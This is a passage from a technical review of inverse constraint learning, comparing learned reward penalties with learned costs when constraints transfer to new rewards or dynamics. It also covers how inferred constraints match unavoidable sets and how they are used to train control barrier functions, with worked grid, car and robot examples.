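
where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and R is the largest reward. K depends on the largest reward and cost, and on the smallest non-zero difference between the value of an action and that of the expert's policy.

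Yue and colleagues emphasise that the bound for costs has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at a discount factor of 0.9. They attribute it to the need to estimate how much more each unused action would have earned. The constants widen the gap further. If the largest reward and cost are both 1 and the smallest difference in value is 0.1, the bound for costs is about 93,000 times the bound for corrections. Both bounds are upper limits, so the true difference could be much smaller.

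### A correction that fails in a new environment

Their worked example is a grid of two columns and five rows. The agent starts at the bottom left, reaching the goal at the top left gives a reward of 10, and the middle cell of the left column is forbidden. The discount factor is 0.7. A reward correction of −3 for entering the forbidden cell makes the expert's detour optimal, because from the cell below it, going up is worth −3 + 0.7 × 7 = 1.9, while stepping right to start the detour is worth 0.7 × 3.43 ≈ 2.4.

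In the new environment, the goal reward is 20 and moves from some cells are partly random. Going up is now worth −3 + 0.7 × 14 = 6.8 and the detour about 4.0, so the corrected reward leads the agent into the forbidden cell. The change in goal reward alone would have caused this, because even with reliable moves the correction fails when the goal reward exceeds about 12.

Yue and colleagues' general condition for failure follows the same pattern. In the original environment, the expert's action has a higher corrected value than the forbidden one. If the new environment raises the forbidden action's value relative to the alternatives by more than this difference, the agent takes the forbidden action.

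An inferred hard constraint has no such margin, because a budget of zero excludes any action whose learned cost is positive, whatever the new reward. Yue and colleagues prove this for actions that would have earned more than the expert's policy in both environments.

That condition misses some real bans. Suppose a rule also bars the third route in the earlier example. The expert has no reason to take that route anyway, so its inferred cost is zero. If a new task makes the route worth 12, the learned constraint lets the agent take it.

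### Tests in grids and with HalfCheetah

Yue and colleagues compared learning reward corrections with learning costs in four 49-cell grids with hard constraints. In the new versions of the grids, the share of random moves rose from 5% to 10%, and the reward for reaching the goal rose from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15. Learning corrections was faster in the original grids, but the corrected rewards led agents into forbidden cells in the new ones. Agents using the learned costs reached zero violations, and their reward approached the expert's.

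Rewards rose sharply in three of the grids, where a fixed penalty would be expected to fail. The changes in a HalfCheetah test were milder, with rewards only 10% higher and slight noise in the agent's observations. The correction still failed to keep the robot from crossing the wall, while the learned cost transferred better. But the test had only three training runs, and it changed the reward and the observations together, so their effects can't be separated.

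In these tests, the agent added the learned correction unchanged to the new reward, so the tests don't contradict Hugessen and colleagues' proposal to reuse a learned penalty as a cost. A direct comparison would give both functions the same budget in the new task.

### Positive budgets and new dynamics

A positive budget weakens the case for costs. In one of the grids, Yue and colleagues set the budget at 0.015 and raised the goal's reward in steps of 0.2. The corrected reward was safe up to 1.4 but unsafe at 1.6, while the learned cost was safe at every level up to 2. Their proof for positive budgets is much narrower than this result, because it requires unchanged dynamics and an expert policy that remains optimal in the new task.

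A learned cost that explains the expert's behavior can still fail under new dynamics. In another of their examples, going through a cell costs 1 and the budget is 0.8, ignoring discounting. The observer infers a cost of 0.85, which is enough to explain why the expert never goes through. The dynamics then change so that an attempt to enter the cell succeeds only 90% of the time. The true expected cost of an attempt is 0.9, still over budget, but the expected cost under the learned value is 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, so the agent makes the attempt.

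The example considers only deterministic policies. An expert that could randomise would go through the cell on 80% of trips, which would give the observer direct evidence about the cost. With a deterministic expert, the observer can tell that an action was over budget but not by how much.

A learned cost can also be safe but too strict. Yue and colleagues bound the loss this can cause when the true constraint stays the same. The bound grows with the error in the learned cost and with the difference between the old and new dynamics, which they measure by principal angles, as in the work on transferring rewards. The bound is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.9, an entropy weight of 1 and values of r − λc up to 1, it multiplies one of the error terms by more than a hundred million. The proof also relies on a finite λ for an entropy-regularised agent, which does not exist under a hard constraint.

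The table gives the better choice for each kind of change. "Cost" includes a learned penalty that the agent reuses as a cost.

| What changes | Hard constraint | Positive budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Penalty, because training is simpler | Penalty, if the expert is entropy-regularised |
| Reward | Cost, for actions that were already tempting in the original task | Cost, because λ can adjust to the new reward |
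| Dynamics | Cost, though it may be too strict | Neither has a general guarantee |

### Why inference recovers the unavoidable set

A learned hard constraint can become too strict under new dynamics because it depends on how the expert's vehicle or body moves. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that ideal inference recovers the unavoidable set, meaning the states from which a violation can no longer be avoided, rather than the forbidden set, which does not depend on the dynamics.

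The first part of the argument compares two rules, one against entering the forbidden set and one against entering the unavoidable set. Any policy that obeys the first rule also stays out of the unavoidable set, so the two rules permit exactly the same policies. The best policy is therefore the same under both, whatever the reward. An observer can't determine which rule this expert follows from its safe behaviour, however much of it they see.

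The second part shows which set an ideal classifier marks:

1. Train an entropy-regularised policy without any constraint. It visits every state at least occasionally.
2. Compare it with an entropy-regularised expert, who visits every state outside the unavoidable set at least occasionally and never enters the set.
3. Train a classifier to separate the two sets of visited states. The best possible output for a state s is log(ρ₀(s) / ρ_E(s)), where ρ₀ and ρ_E are the shares of time that the unconstrained policy and the expert spend there.

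If the unconstrained policy spends 2% of its time in a state and the expert spends 4%, the output is log(0.02/0.04), or about −0.7. The expert never enters the unavoidable set, so the output there is infinite. One round of training is therefore enough in theory.

Step 2 is a strong assumption. Real experts leave many safe states unvisited, and the classifier would mark those too. Even an entropy-regularised expert can't visit a safe area if every path to it passes through a forbidden state. Qadri and colleagues note that combining demonstrations of many tasks makes the assumption easier to satisfy, because different tasks take the expert to different states.

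### Better and worse brakes

The car approaching a wall shows how the unavoidable set depends on the dynamics. Its speed ranges from 0 to 3 metres per step, and in the original example the driver could lower it by 1 at each step. The table adds two cars with better brakes.

| Largest drop in speed per step | States in the unavoidable set, apart from the wall |
|---|---|
| 1 | Speed 2 at 1 metre; speed 3 at 1, 2 or 3 metres |
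| 2 | Speed 3 at 1 metre |
| 3 | None |

If the expert drives the first car, ideal inference produces a constraint that forbids four states. All four are harmless for a learner driving the third car, which can stop at once from any speed, so the learner has to slow down for no reason. If the learner starts 3 metres from the wall at speed 3, no policy satisfies the constraint.

Transfer in the other direction can be safe if the learner plans ahead. An expert in the third car reveals only the wall, but a learner in the first car can work out its own unavoidable set from that. A learner that only checks whether its next state is permitted would drive up to the wall at speed 2 and be unable to stop.

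Under Qadri and colleagues' assumptions, moving a constraint from a moderately agile vehicle to a less agile one does not make the learner too cautious, although they argue that it does in this case too. They assume that the less agile vehicle's unavoidable set contains the moderately agile one's. Any policy that keeps the less agile vehicle safe already stays out of the larger set, so a ban on the smaller set rules out no safe policy. In the example, an expert in the second car adds a ban on speed 3 at 1 metre, which the first car had to avoid anyway.

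The survey by Liu and colleagues gives a similar example from highway driving, in which cars merging slowly in good weather can safely leave less space than cars moving fast in bad weather. A following distance learned on a dry road includes the braking distance on that road, so it would be too short in rain. The learner could work out the right distance only if it knew how the car brakes on a wet road and treated the collision itself as forbidden.

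### Tests with a simulated car

Qadri and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated car that had to steer around a circular obstacle while a disturbance pushed it off course. The speed and turning controls ranged from −1.5 to 1.5 in an agile version of the car and from −0.7 to 0.7 in a less agile one. They applied Kim and colleagues' multi-task method to about 200 demonstrations for each version, each demonstration with its own start and goal.

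They also computed the true unavoidable sets on a grid of eight million points. The set was close to the obstacle for the agile car and clearly larger for the other car. The learned constraints had shapes similar to these sets. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to areas that few demonstrations covered. The evidence for the match is mainly visual, because the accuracy scores in their chart are, according to its caption, for a comparison with the obstacle rather than with the unavoidable set.

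These results may explain why earlier work seemed to recover the forbidden set itself. Qadri and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments commonly used agile systems, for which the two sets almost coincide. The choice of inputs can also hide the difference. When Anwar and colleagues transferred a wall from the Ant robot to the Point robot, their classifier used only positions, so it couldn't represent states that are dangerous only at high speed.

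Qadri and colleagues suggest learning from features that don't depend on the dynamics, much as that classifier did. They also propose collecting demonstrations under several kinds of dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. With experts in all three cars above, only the wall would stay forbidden. With experts in only the first two, speed 3 at 1 metre would also stay forbidden, so for each harmless state the method needs at least one expert who can escape from it. Combining constraints this way also makes it more likely that a truly forbidden state is missed. If each of three constraints independently misses it 5% of the time, their intersection misses it 14% of the time. Qadri and colleagues have not yet tested either proposal.

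### Building a safety filter from demonstrations

For a controller on the same system, the dependence on dynamics is useful. A control barrier function B assigns a number to each state, positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. It must always be possible to choose a control that satisfies

dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(B) = B, for example, B may fall at a rate of at most 0.5 when it equals 0.5, and may not fall at all when it reaches zero. A system that obeys the inequality therefore never leaves the region. A safety filter lets another controller pursue the task and changes its commands as little as possible to satisfy the inequality.

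The system must always be able to stay in the region, and the largest such region consists of the states outside the unavoidable set. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* therefore uses a learned constraint to label states as safe or unsafe, and trains a neural barrier function on those labels. The method needs the system's dynamics and the task controller, but no description of what counts as failure.

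The table compares this method with ROCBF, which treats states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, and with a barrier function trained on the true labels. Each cell gives the collision rate, then the success rate.

| Task | ROCBF | Learned constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% / 10% | 0% / 81% | 0% / 86% |
| Inverted pendulum | 5% / 95% | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% |
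| Steered car | 69% / 6% | 1.8% / 98% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 75% / 0% | 17% / 77% | 1.5% / 98% |

The learned labels were nearly as good as the true ones on the pendulum and the car, but much worse on the quadrotor. Part of that gap came from a training shortcut that tried a grid of possible controls instead of retraining the barrier function in every round. Without the shortcut, the quadrotor's collision rate fell to 9% and its success rate rose to 88%, but training took about 25% longer.

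The demonstrations suited the method unusually well because the simulated experts used the same task controller as the learner and departed from it only to stay safe. A human who deviates for some other reason would leave safe states unvisited, and the method would label those states unsafe. The results also depended heavily on the threshold that separates safe from unsafe labels, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the four tasks.
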